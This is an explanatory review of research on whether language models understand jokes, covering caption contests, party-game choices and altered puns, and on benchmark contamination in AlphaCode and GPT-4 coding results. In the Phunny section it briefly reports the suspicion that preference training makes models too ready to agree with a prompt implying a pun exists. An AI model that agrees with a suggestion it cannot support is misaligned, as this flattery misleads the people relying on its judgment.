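Crowdworkers described the 704 cartoons in 2021, so they are all at least five years old, and some are much older. The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026) gives a date of August 2007 for a cartoon that researchers still use, in which a giant amoeba fills an airplane seat. The material has also been easy to download for years. Radev, Stent and colleagues released a large set of cartoons and captions with *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015), and Hessel and colleagues put their own data online, including the explanations.

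Memorisation would help most with ranking. People reprint finalists and winners, while the thousands of rejected captions hardly appear outside research collections, so a model could choose the more familiar caption without considering the cartoon. That does not work for matching, because all five captions were successful in some contest. The model would need to have memorised which caption went with which cartoon.

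Hessel and colleagues checked whether a contest's age affected its difficulty for GPT-3 and CLIP, and found that later contests were, if anything, very slightly easier. This is weak evidence that the models hadn't seen the contests in training, since the training data could have included both old and recent ones. For models released since then, it is safest to assume that all of the cartoons and winning captions were available for training.

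### Getting a joke and guessing which joke people like

*Anamnesis* (2026), a July paper that still uses the ranking task, includes one pair of captions, both apparently spoken by someone selling a house: "It comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center" and "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today." Anyone who understands English can explain both, but a person can explain a joke well and still find it dull. The second caption won, which you couldn't tell from the explanations.

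Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Humor in AI*, released more than 250 million crowd ratings of 2.2 million captions from eight years of the contest. Visitors to a website mark each caption as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. An algorithm shows promising captions more often, so the leading ones collect between 1,000 and 5,000 ratings and the weakest fewer than 100, according to Zhang and colleagues. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable at the top but rougher further down.

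Zhou and colleagues used these ratings to test explanation and preference separately. Their main test pairs a caption from the crowd's top ten with one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009. They had OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview explain the captions, and a humour expert judged more than 85% of its explanations good. Yet when they gave such explanations to GPT-4o, its accuracy at picking the funnier caption rose only from 73% to 76%. GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%. One likely reason is that the researchers told the explaining model in the prompt that each caption was the winner and asked why it was funny, which gave GPT-4o a good case for both captions.

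Asking GPT-4o to play a character hardly helped either. It scored 73.5% with no character, 73.5% as Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who created the contest, and 76.5% as a female lawyer. These trials used 200 pairs, too few for a three-point difference to mean much. On the full test, GPT-4o with the best character, examples and explanations scored only 67.3%.

Training on the crowd's choices did help. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, and it reached 82.4% on 100 other cartoons. Without any explanations it still reached 79.4%, so about 12 of the 15 points gained came from learning which captions people had picked. Five experts averaged 78%, and the best of them, Mankoff, who also co-wrote the study, got 85.3%. The comparison is loose, because the experts saw the cartoons and judged only 50 pairs, always the top caption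 against the one ranked 1,000. On a harder test, which paired captions ranked in the 30s with captions ranked just over 300, the trained model got 63.2% and the experts averaged 61.6%.

This is more clearly progress in predicting one audience than progress in creative understanding, which is how Zhou and colleagues present it. A few thousand examples can teach a model what voters in this contest enjoy without improving its understanding of the individual jokes. For the same reason, the earlier low scores were not good evidence that GPT-4o failed to get the jokes.

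More recent models still predict people's choices badly when they haven't been trained on the audience. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) used records of an online version of *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players fill the blank in a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. They gave 4,947 rounds to five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4), showing each model every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time. The models chose the player's card in 13% to 18% of rounds. Guessing gives 10%, and ignoring the sentence and always picking the card that is most popular overall gives 19.1%.

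That result may be less dismal than it looks, because each round records only one player's choice, and the data can't show how often two players would agree. A program that the researchers trained on players' choices got only 19.8%, so the highest achievable score may be low. It is more telling that the models agreed with each other in 21% to 45% of rounds, much more often than they agreed with people. Part of this has little to do with humour. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last. Four of the five models chose jokes about bodies far more often than players did, and all five chose fewer about politics. Fettach and colleagues could predict 36% of Grok's choices from a card's topic and position, without looking at the sentence the card was supposed to complete.

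### Training a model on a theory of humour

Crowd ratings may teach a model taste. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (April 2026), Vural, Kukul and colleagues instead tried to teach models how jokes work. They used three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model that takes images as well as text, with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights. Their method, called incongruity-resolution supervision, has three stages.

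They first trained the model further on next-token prediction, using 4,123 documents. Most of the text came from podcasts and panels in which cartoonists and contest regulars argue about captions, along with written commentary and books on caption writing. A little under 30% was general text, to keep the model from becoming too narrow.

The next stage used 5,163 worked examples of matching and ranking. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these from human descriptions of the cartoons, following a fixed plan: say what is strange about the scene, work out who is speaking, reconstruct the story, look for wordplay and references in each caption, then choose. Its prompt could also include the correct answer, with an instruction to support it. The example for the amoeba on the plane starts from the fact that germs are microscopic and this one fills a seat. After ruling out a caption about a medical co-pay and another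 about a bar, it gives the answer as "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats", because the line applies ordinary airline etiquette to a germ. GPT-4o then replaced references to "the description" with phrases such as "When I look at the cartoon", and human annotators corrected examples that failed automatic checks.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on the same questions. With the weights that Vural and colleagues settled on, the reward for an attempt was

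$$R = 0.4A + 0.2F + A\,(0.2P + 0.2S)$$

Here A is 1 if the model chose the right caption and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if the answer had the required format. P and S are scores from a smaller language model used as a judge, assumed here to run from 0 to 1. For P, the judge counted how many facts from a list of up to ten about the cartoon appeared in the model's reasoning. For S, the judge checked the chosen caption for everyday phrasing, punctuation, wordplay, metaphor and a punchline at the end.

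A wrong answer could score at most 0.2, and a right one in the correct format between 0.6 and 1. The model made three attempts at each question, and training made those that scored above the average of the three more probable. If the three scored 1, 0.8 and 0.2, the average would be 0.67, so training would make the first two more probable and the third less probable.

This reward doesn't measure whether the model has explained the joke correctly. P counts visual facts. As the judge's instructions are worded, S depends on the caption, not the reasoning, so it should be about the same for every attempt that picks the right caption. The theory enters mainly through the worked examples.

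### What the training achieved

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest model before and after training, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3, and two human comparisons. All the models in it worked from the images.

| Task | Guessing | Qwen 72B before | Qwen 72B after | o3 | Students | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 20 | 56.0 | 69.3 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 100 |
| Ranking, crowd's choice | 50 | 55.6 | 76.1 | 62.9 | 65.6 | 100 |
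| Top 10 against rank 1,000 | 50 | 53.7 | 62.6 | 69.1 | 54.7 | 60 |
| Rank 30 against rank 300 | 50 | 50.3 | 50.9 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 40 |

The smaller models improved too. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 42.7% to 59.7% on matching and from 55.1% to 64.4% on ranking. The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 46.7% to 62.7% on matching and from 49.9% to 68.1% on ranking. On the hardest pairs, no version did clearly better than guessing.

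In December the press reported a score of 76.1%, against 65.6% for people. The people were 21 graduate students from the researchers' group at a Turkish university, who answered 15 questions per task. They scored 53% on matching, while the three people in the 2022 study scored 94%, so "human level" on this test depends heavily on how well the humans know the magazine and its culture. The expert, who belonged to the research team, got everything right on the two easier tasks but did little better than chance at predicting the crowd's choices on the others.

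The comparison with o3 is also uneven, since Qwen had been trained on thousands of contest questions and o3, as far as is publicly known, had not. In matching, where that training mattered less, o3 was 14 points ahead. Given the image, it did about as well as GPT-4 had in 2023 when given a human-written description. On pairs similar to those in the third row, the GPT-4o that Zhou and colleagues trained on the crowd's choices had reached 82.4%, though it is a different model and worked from corrected descriptions.

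Vural and colleagues name the worked examples as the main source of improvement, but their results for the 7-billion-parameter model suggest otherwise, at least for matching. The first two stages together raised matching accuracy from 42.7% to 49%. Reinforcement learning without them raised it to 56.7%, and all three stages raised it to 59.7%. When the researchers kept every stage but rewarded only right answers and correct format, accuracy was 60.7%, so the two judge scores added nothing there. The ranking results support their explanation more, with 59% for reinforcement learning alone and 64.4% for the full method. With one run of each version and 385 questions, a five-point gap is only suggestive.

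Gemini 2.5 Flash attributed 81 of the largest model's 92 remaining errors in matching to misreading the picture and none to misunderstanding wordplay. In ranking, where both captions fit the picture, it attributed 45 of 92 errors to misunderstanding the humour. This fits the suspicion that matching requires little sense of humour once a model has seen the scene correctly.

### Coached explanations as evidence

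A model trained only on right answers may use any cue that predicts them. If a model first generates a description of what is odd about the scene, and then an explanation of how the caption makes sense of it, a reader can check whether a step is missing. If those steps determine the model's choice, success would also be evidence of understanding in the stricter sense, which requires the right kind of internal process.

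Coaching weakens that inference, though. When an uncoached model points out the incongruity in a cartoon, this is some evidence that it noticed one. A model coached on thousands of examples in which every answer begins by pointing out an incongruity will do the same, whether or not it has found the right one. Some of the examples may also have been arguments for an answer that DeepSeek-R1 already had. A model can learn from these to write a good defence of a caption it chose for other reasons.

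In one of the failures that Vural and colleagues print, a doctor listens through a stethoscope, and the caption is "Sounds like a bird....no, a plane!", a reference to the catchphrase about Superman. The trained model chose this caption and mentioned Superman, but it explained that the position of the stethoscope "mirrors Superman's iconic flying pose", which is nonsense. The explanation had the parts that the theory requires, an odd scene and a link to the caption, but the model made up the link.

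The model's explanations improved less than its choices of caption. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning on matching questions on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the model averaged 0.34 when asked to reason step by step. After training, it averaged 0.40, while its accuracy rose from 49.3% to 62.7%. The worked examples it had trained on averaged 0.90 with the same judge. If better reasoning about the jokes had produced most of the gain in accuracy, one would expect the reasoning scores to have risen more.

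On balance, the same explanation is weaker evidence of understanding if the model was trained on the theory. The model's choices of caption are about as strong evidence as those of any other model that has practised on the contest. Other kinds of test then matter more, because practice on *New Yorker* captions should not help much with them unless the model has learned something general.

Vural and colleagues ran two such tests, both with the 7-billion-parameter model only. The first, YesBut, consists of two-panel cartoons whose panels contradict each other, and the model has to choose the underlying message or a fitting title. Training on the caption contest raised its accuracy from 43.2% to 74.9% on messages and from 29.1% to 63.3% on titles. These gains are large, and the test has more than a thousand questions of each type, in a format the model had not been trained on. The second test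 used only 29 images, the humorous part of the DeepEval collection. Accuracy rose from 10% to 54% on the images' deeper meaning, from 24% to 100% on descriptions and from 34% to 63% on titles.

The gain on YesBut is the study's best evidence that the training taught something general. But the untrained model scored so low that part of the gain may come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions about cartoons in the required format. A model trained on the same captions, with rewards only for right answers and no worked examples, would get the same practice with the format, so comparing the two models' scores on YesBut would show how much the theory added.

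## Puns altered so that they no longer work

A model that explains a pun correctly may have memorised an explanation, or may only have recognised a kind of sentence that usually contains a pun. Researchers can check for both by changing the sentence so that the pun no longer works and asking about it again. The altered sentence still looks familiar, but the memorised answer is now wrong. Puns suit this test because changing a single word usually ruins them. Tests that pose familiar coding problems in rare programming languages rely on a similar idea.

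### The parts of a pun

Each pun researchers test has four parts: a pun word in the sentence, an alternative word it brings to mind, and a sense for each. In "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me", both words are "hit". In one sense the ball struck the speaker, and in the other the speaker realised what was happening. In "I bought a boat because it was for sail", the pun word is "sail" and the alternative word is "sale", which readers have to supply.

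The rest of the sentence has to support both senses. Here the boat supports "sail", and "bought" supports "sale". If the speaker had bought a lamp, "for sail" would look like a spelling mistake.

Markers can check an explanation for each of these parts. *A good pun is its own reword* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on puns from the same 2017 competition that later supplied half of the 600-joke test. Three annotators checked whether the explanations of 200 puns included each part. When the two words were spelled differently, GPT-4-Turbo mentioned the alternative word in 90% of its explanations, GPT-3.5-Turbo in 55% and a small Llama 2 model in 11%. Humans mentioned it in 97% of theirs.

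The models had more trouble with sentences that contained no pun. Xu and colleagues asked each question twice, with instructions biased first towards "pun" and then towards "non-pun". On one set of non-puns, GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly rejected 22% with the "pun" wording and 73% with the "non-pun" wording. GPT-4-Turbo's results varied much less, at 63% and 68%, and rose to 76% and 77% when it was given a definition of puns and six examples.

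Most of the non-puns in that study were proverbs, such as "A man's home is his castle", or jokes of other kinds. A model can reject a famous proverb just by recognizing it. The results, which come from models now more than two years old, are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can detect that a pun has stopped working.

### Newly collected puns

In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2025) tested that directly on seven models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Mistral 3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and a Llama model trained on R1's output.

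The researchers first collected 128 puns that were missing from existing research collections. They took some from websites, recalled some from memory and made up others, so not all of them were new to the models. One is the old joke in which a buffalo says "Bison" to his son, which sounds like "bye, son." Mistral 3 rewrote each pun as a similar sentence with no pun in it, and the researchers checked the results by hand. In the rewritten buffalo joke, the buffalo asks his son a question, and the reply is "I do not know."

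Two measures describe how well a model separates puns from non-puns. Precision is the share of the sentences it calls puns that really are puns. Recall is the share of the real puns that it finds. A model that calls every sentence a pun has a recall of 100%, but if only half the sentences are puns, its precision is 50%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

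A model that always answers "pun" gets an F1 score of 66.7%. With the best prompt for each, the seven models had F1 scores from 75.0% to 86.9% on the newly collected set, where GPT-4o scored highest, and from 84.5% to 93.0% on a cleaned-up version of the 2017 collection.

The gap was far larger for RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model that Zangari and colleagues trained on part of the 2017 collection. RoBERTa scored 92.5%, about as well as GPT-4o, on a different part that shared no pun words with the first. On the newly collected puns it scored 64.0%, less than it would have scored by calling everything a pun. It had evidently learned what puns in the 2017 collection look like, so a high score on those puns doesn't require much grasp of how puns work. This result doesn't show whether the larger models did the same.

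### Familiar templates without the pun

Many of the older puns follow a template. Zangari and colleagues looked for the most common templates by training a simple statistical classifier on short word sequences and checking which sequences best predicted a pun. They settled on six, including "Old … never die, they just …", "I used to … but …" and "She was only a … daughter, but …". In the test portion of the 2017 collection, 173 sentences fit one of the six templates and 171 of those were puns, so anyone who answered "pun" whenever they saw a template would almost always be right.

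The researchers then built PunnyPattern, a dataset on which that habit fails. It has 1,200 sentences, with 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each template. One pun is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke." In the matching non-pun, the comedian's life "became chaotic". GPT-4o wrote the non-puns and some of the puns, under human supervision.

DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of 98.3% on PunnyPattern and a precision of 69.5%. It therefore found about 590 of the 600 puns. If those 590 were 69.5% of everything it called a pun, it called about 849 sentences puns, and roughly 260 of these were false alarms. In other words, it saw a pun in more than 40% of the sentences that had none. (The published figures are averages over the six templates, so the count is approximate.)

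R1's precision was about 16 points higher on the 2017 collection than on PunnyPattern, but this gap slightly exaggerates the effect of the templates. About four of those points arise because the older set contains more puns than non-puns, which raises precision even if a model's behaviour stays the same. The share of non-puns that each model wrongly labelled as puns is a fairer comparison. For R1, it rose from about 23% on the older set to 43% on PunnyPattern, and for GPT-4o from about 2% to 22%.

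All seven models also found a larger share of the real puns in PunnyPattern than in the older set, as one would expect if the template itself pushes a model towards "pun", whether or not a pun is there. The templates "Old … never die", "I used to" and "Doctor, Doctor" misled the models most, while sentences beginning "When the" gave them little trouble. GPT-4o had the best precision of the seven, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the non-puns.

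### Four ways to ruin a pun

PunnyPattern's non-puns are mostly sensible sentences. For PunBreak, Zangari and colleagues instead started with 200 working puns, such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", where "dragon" also suggests "drag on". In half of the puns, both meanings share one spelling, and in the other half they have different spellings. The researchers replaced the pun word in each in four different ways meant to spoil the joke, which gave 800 altered puns, and added 100 unrelated sentences as a control.

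For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of sentences each classified correctly with the prompt that had worked best for it in the earlier tests.

| Version | How the sentence ends | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working pun | "… to dragon" | 92.8 | 90.5 | 99.8 |
| Synonym of the pun word | "… to wyvern" | 37.3 | 35.2 | 25.5 |
| Synonym of the alternative word | "… to prolong" | 58.7 | 51.5 | 35.3 |
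| Sound-alike nonsense | "… to brag gone" | 32.5 | 23.3 | 10.5 |
| Random word | "… to tick" | 57.5 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| Unrelated control sentence | – | 99.0 | 94.0 | 84.7 |

GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the sound-alike versions and 59% in its best category. The control sentences show that it called sentences puns when they resembled puns, rather than indiscriminately.

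The authors' university, Cardiff, drew a stronger conclusion in a press release. *Why the long interface?* (2025) puts the models' success rate with "unfamiliar puns" at as low as 20%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure is close to Gemini 2.0 Flash's average of 19% over the four kinds of ruined pun, but those sentences are all supposed to be non-puns, not unfamiliar puns. A model that always answered "pun" would score zero on them and 100% on the originals. A better comparison mixes the 200 working puns with their 200 sound-alike versions, where always answering "pun" scores 50%. R1 would get about 55% on that mixture and GPT-4o about 63%, which is poor but not worse than guessing.

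The sound-alike versions are also the least convincing non-puns. "Brag gone" still sounds like "drag on", and "long" still supports that reading, though the sentence has lost the dragon that belonged in a fairy tale. A generous reader might call it, and some other sentences in that row, bad puns. Random words make a cleaner test, since "tick" has nothing to do with dragons or with dragging on. GPT-4o still classified more than 40% of the random-word sentences as puns.

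Even a random word can produce a pun by accident. In one PunBreak sentence, frogs are happy because "They eat whatever feather them", where "feather" presumably replaced "bugs". R1 explained this as a play on "fed them". A human annotator rated the sentence two out of five as a pun, where zero meant no pun. Zangari and colleagues tried to avoid such accidents, but they acknowledge that language experts did not fully validate the labels. Correcting a few wrong labels would not make 42% a good score, but such errors do make the exact percentages less reliable.

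It is also unclear what the question meant. In one altered sentence, German sausage jokes "are just the sausage". GPT-4o called it a pun on "the wurst", the expression that the researchers had removed. In another, a computer-literate dog's bark might be "worse than his octet". An octet is a group of eight bits, or a byte, and R1 named "bite" as the alternative word. In both cases the model recovered the original joke, from memory or by working it out, but failed to say that the new sentence no longer contained it.

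A person who recognised the joke might also answer "yes" if they thought the question was whether somebody had attempted a pun. The prompt defined a pun and gave three examples of non-puns (two proverbs and a joke without wordplay), but none of them was a ruined pun. Zangari and colleagues note that including some ruined puns might reduce the errors, and that nobody has tested this yet.

Given the definition and examples and asked only for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the random-word versions. It rejected 58% when it also had to name the pun word and the alternative word. This suggests that it failed partly because it answered without looking for a second word, and that having to look for one helped it detect that there was none. R1, which reasons before answering anyway, gained only about three percentage points from a similar request.

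The study does not include human accuracy on PunBreak, so it cannot show how far below people the models were. Most fluent readers would surely notice that something was wrong with "a tendency to tick", but it is unclear how many would reject "brag gone".

### The reasons models gave for puns that were not there

When a model wrongly calls a sentence a pun, the error is more informative if the model has to justify its answer. Zangari and colleagues sampled 80 such errors from each of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and R1, and hired five native English speakers to examine the explanations. The annotators answered up to nine questions about each explanation, such as whether a word can have the sense the model gave it, and whether anything else in the sentence supports that sense.

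An answer could contain several faults. The most common was claiming a meaning that the sentence didn't support, which occurred in 66 of GPT-4o's 80 answers, 50 of R1's and 49 of Llama's. The second most common was pairing words that neither sound nor look alike, with 50 cases for GPT-4o, 39 for Llama and 27 for R1. Only 9, 17 and 8 answers respectively gave a word a meaning it doesn't have.

Zangari and colleagues open their paper with a pun that relies on two meanings of "attention", in which they replaced that word with "ukulele". GPT-4o still found a pun and tried to justify it by pairing "ukulele" with an expression that does not sound enough like it. Another explanation treated "wyvern", in the fairy-tale sentence, as a play on "wizen", which means to dry up and shrivel. Both definitions are correct, but the words sound different and nothing in the sentence is shrivelling.

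Like a correct explanation, each of these gives two words, two meanings and a claimed connection. The models filled in this form with whatever was available, much as ChatGPT did in 2023 when Jentzsch and Kersting asked it why a meaningless riddle was funny. Such answers are good evidence that a model can write a fluent explanation without having found a pun.

The counts are less certain than the examples. In a trial run, the annotators agreed only moderately (0.41 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect). The researchers also told them that the sentences were non-puns and asked them to help evaluate "how wrong the AI agent's answers are", which could have made them stricter. Even so, in three of the six cases printed in full, the annotator gave the supposed non-pun at least one point for quality. The researchers also asked about accidental puns but dropped the answers because they were too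 inconsistent.

The sample consists entirely of false alarms, so it also doesn't show how models explain real puns. They did much better on those. When GPT-4o recognised a pun from the 2017 collection, it correctly named an average of 1.8 of its two words, compared with about 1.5 for the newly collected puns. GPT-4o could usually find the parts of a real pun, but it often could not tell when a part was missing. Jose Camacho-Collados, a co-author, therefore goes too far when he says in the press release that the models' understanding of puns "is just an illusion".

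Models probably have trouble with sound partly because they process text as tokens. A model may receive "dragon" as a single token, and nothing in the token shows that the word sounds like "drag on". The model has to learn this indirectly, from rhymes, spelling mistakes and text about pronunciation. But tokens cannot fully explain the models' mistakes, because the most common one, giving a word a meaning that the sentence does not support, has nothing to do with sound.

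*Words at Play* (2026) found similar results with spoken puns. It compared people with models that take speech as input, using 60 examples for each task. Some models matched people on certain tasks, but they were still far behind at working out the unspoken alternative word, such as "office" in "Dentists don't like a hard day at the orifice."

### New puns, with human scores

PunBreak's puns were mostly old, and it had no human results. In *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?*, from the same year, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025) included a human comparison and wrote 350 new puns for a test called Phunny. The answer to the question in their title is "dogma". In all the puns, the answer begins with the name of the animal or object in the question but is otherwise unrelated to it.

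To check that the puns were new, the researchers searched the web for each one and had Gemini 1.5 Flash look for it in the top ten results. They removed 20 puns, 16 of them about cans, such as the can "that you can row in" (a canoe). The search could have missed jokes on obscure pages or in books, but a model is still much less likely to have memorised these puns than the ones from 2017.

Cocchieri and colleagues spoiled each pun in two ways, replacing the subject with either a related word or an unrelated one. For example, a cat might become a pet or a bus. The models and 20 volunteers fluent in English had to say whether they got the joke and explain why. An answer to a real pun counted as correct only if the explanation matched the researchers'.

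| | Real puns explained | Related word: rejected | Unrelated word: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.9% | 94.4% | 87.3% |
| o3-mini | 78.3% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70.0% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 17.4% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6% | 35.7% | 44.9% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was the best of the nine models at explaining real puns but nearly the worst at rejecting altered ones. It accepted "cartographer" as a pun for a van that draws maps, explaining that the joke plays on the word's usual meaning. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, another reasoning model, accepted "grammar" as a pun for a jar that deals with language rules, because the word supposedly sounds like "gram jar".

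Some versions with a related word are still jokes. "What do you call a pet that blocks vision? Cataract" works to some extent, since a cat is a pet. But the volunteers rejected these versions even more often than the others, and accidental puns can't explain why o3-mini also accepted 94% of the versions with an unrelated word.

Phunny's prompt is a more serious problem. After each pun it asked "Did you get it?", which implies that there is something to get. Developers train models partly on people's preferences, which can make the models too ready to agree. Zangari and colleagues suspect that this tendency explains the errors on PunBreak, although their prompt was neutral and GPT-4o had no trouble saying "no" to the control sentences. Phunny's volunteers got the same instructions as the models and were not fooled, so the wording does not excuse the models' errors. But a model may have either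 failed to see that the pun was broken or gone along with the suggestion that it worked.

The volunteers also had the advantage of judging 30 puns each, drawn at random from a set in which two-thirds were spoiled. After a few of these, a person could work out that the answer should begin with the subject. As far as the prompts show, the models saw each pun separately and without examples. The human scores may therefore partly reflect practice during the test.

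o3-mini supplied the right answer to 93.9% of the new puns and GPT-4o to 79.9%, against 85.7% for a second group of 20 people. This time both the models and the people had five examples to work from. When given a subject such as "dog", o3-mini also wrote a new pun of the same kind in 93.5% of cases, against 88.7% for a third group of people. Supplying the answer is a bit like solving a crossword clue, with a definition and the first letters given, so it favours a solver with a huge vocabulary. Cocchieri and colleagues similarly note the demands it places on people's memory. But because the puns were new, o3-mini could hardly have reached 93.9% by recalling them.

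This result suggests that memorisation alone does not explain the failures. A solver that had only memorised old jokes should struggle with new ones, but o3-mini completed the new puns better than people did and then accepted nearly every broken one. It could use the rule that the answer begins with the subject to find an answer, but did not use it to check one it was given. If understanding means changing one's answer when the correct answer changes, it requires this check too, and by that measure every model in the study did far worse than the volunteers.

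### Whether newer models still do this

The models in both studies are now well behind the frontier. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published PunBreak results for this year's models.

General progress since then makes a better score likely, but how much better is unclear. Of the models Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus changed their answers least when the instructions favored the opposite answer. In the 2025 studies, however, more capable models did not reliably do better. R1 rejected fewer ruined puns than GPT-4o in every category, and o3-mini explained real puns best but rejected almost no false ones. If training on mathematics and code teaches a model to find an answer to every question, it could even make this error more common.

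Pun research from 2026 does little to settle the matter. *PunGraph*, from September, reports that models' wrong interpretations of same-spelling puns tend not to match the dictionary senses of the pun word, but it focuses on small models such as Qwen2.5-7B, released in 2024.

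## AlphaCode and the drop in scores on problems newer than the training data

Researchers can also look for memorisation without altering the problems, by comparing a model's scores on contest problems from before and after its training cutoff. A large drop on the later problems suggests that the model had stored some of the older answers. In 2022 AlphaCode, a system from Google's DeepMind, ranked near the middle of the contestants on problems newer than all of its training data. A year later GPT-4 did much better on old problems than on new ones, and researchers began to design tests that took each problem's date into account.

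### How AlphaCode wrote a program

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system based on a language model with up to 41 billion weights. The researchers first trained the model on 715 gigabytes of code in twelve programming languages from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work. After this stage, the model could write fluent code but solved very few contest problems.

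They then trained AlphaCode further on 13,328 contest problems, most of them with hundreds of human solutions, some right and some wrong. Labels at the top of each problem gave its difficulty, the kind of algorithm it needed, and whether the solution that followed was correct. When they later gave AlphaCode a new problem, they always set the last label to "correct solution".

For each new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The correct labels for a problem's difficulty and algorithm aren't known during a contest, so the researchers picked labels at random for each program. This also helped by making the programs more varied.

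AlphaCode then ran every program on the sample inputs in the problem statement and discarded those that gave a wrong output. On average, only 0.73% of the largest model's programs passed, and for about one problem in ten, none did.

Many of the remaining programs used the same method written in different ways, so submitting all of them would waste attempts. Li and colleagues therefore trained another model to generate more inputs, and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on them, without needing to know which outputs were right. Correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while programs can be wrong in many ways, so the largest group was the most likely to be correct. AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

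Researchers call this approach test-time search: a system generates many candidate solutions, checks them and submits the best.

AlphaCode solved a problem called Backspace, which has a rating of 1500. Someone types a string of letters but may press Backspace instead of any of them, and a program must decide whether they can end up with a given second string. From "ababa" they can get "ba" but not "bb". AlphaCode's program compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves to the next pair. If they don't, the typist must have pressed Backspace there, which also erased the letter before, so the program removes two letters from the first string. When the second string is "bb", the program removes "ba" from the end of "ababa", then "ba" again, which leaves only one letter, too few to make "bb". The problem statement doesn't mention working backwards, so this program is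 more than a translation of the statement into code.

### AlphaCode's results in ten contests

Li and colleagues simulated entering AlphaCode in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 contestants, and submitted its programs to the site's own judge. On average, 54.3% of contestants did better than AlphaCode. The share ranged from 20.9% in its best contest to 73.9% in its worst. The average depends partly on how quickly AlphaCode would have finished. It would be 48.4% with no time penalty and 77.2% with the maximum penalty.

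The researchers estimated AlphaCode's contest rating at 1238, higher than 72% of the users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. They suggest that this looks better than its average rank because stronger contestants enter more often, which makes the field in a typical contest stronger than that group of users as a whole.

Much of AlphaCode's success came from generating many programs and discarding those that failed the sample tests. On 117 problems that the researchers had set aside, the largest model solved 16.9% within ten submissions when it generated 1,000 programs per problem, and 31.8% when it generated a million. Even on the problems it solved, only about 1.5% of its programs passed the sample tests, so it depended on this filter to find a correct one.

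The contest ranks are also better evidence than those percentages. Li and colleagues examined 50 programs that had passed all the tests in their own collection and found that 46% were wrong or too slow for a real contest.

### Whether AlphaCode copied its answers

All of AlphaCode's training data was public by 14 July 2021, and the contests took place in December. To check how much this separation mattered, Li and colleagues took one human solution to each training problem and ran it, unchanged, on the test problems. These solutions solved 4.1% of the test problems when the researchers split the training and test sets at random, and none when they split them by date. A random split evidently leaves some problems in the test set whose answers are already in the training set.

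AlphaCode could still have copied important parts of old solutions. To check, the researchers chose 16 problems with at least 50 correct programs in Python and 50 in C++, and found the longest stretch of text that each program shared with the training data. AlphaCode's programs and human programs shared stretches of similar length, mostly routine code for reading the input. Fewer than 1% of AlphaCode's programs shared more than 600 characters with the contest data, compared with about 3% of the human programs. The researchers also analyzed 50 of AlphaCode's programs by hand and found no copied logic.

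This check detects copied text well but would miss a copied method with new variable names. It also covers only problems AlphaCode had solved many times, which were presumably among the easier ones.

Another experiment resembles the tests with ruined puns. Li and colleagues rewrote some problem descriptions to ask for the opposite, then tested a smaller version of the model on them. The share of programs that solved the original problem fell from 17.1% to 0.1%. It was 19.4% when they described the same problem at greater length. AlphaCode therefore changed its answer when the question changed, rather than recognising a familiar story and producing the usual program, but this doesn't show that it solved the altered problems.

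On a different set of problems, simplifying the descriptions raised the share of correct programs from 3.0% to 15.7%. Part of AlphaCode's difficulty was evidently extracting the task from the story around it.

Taken together, these checks make a strong case that AlphaCode did not simply retrieve finished answers. They can't exclude the reuse of old ideas.

### GPT-4 and twenty easy problems

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a Codeforces rating of 392, which put it in the bottom 5%. It scored in around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. On LeetCode, a site known for job-interview problems, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

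By the Codeforces rating formula, a contestant rated 392 has a 9% chance of solving a problem rated 800, the lowest rating Codeforces gives a problem. AlphaCode, rated 1238, has a 93% chance, though it could choose from up to a million programs.

In March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, the software engineer Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Apart from a small amount of later material, the model's training data ended in September 2021.

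Luck is a poor explanation for such a lopsided result, even in a sample of only twenty problems. If the problems were equally hard, their dates made no difference, and GPT-4 solved ten of them, the probability that all ten were old problems would be 1 in 184,756.

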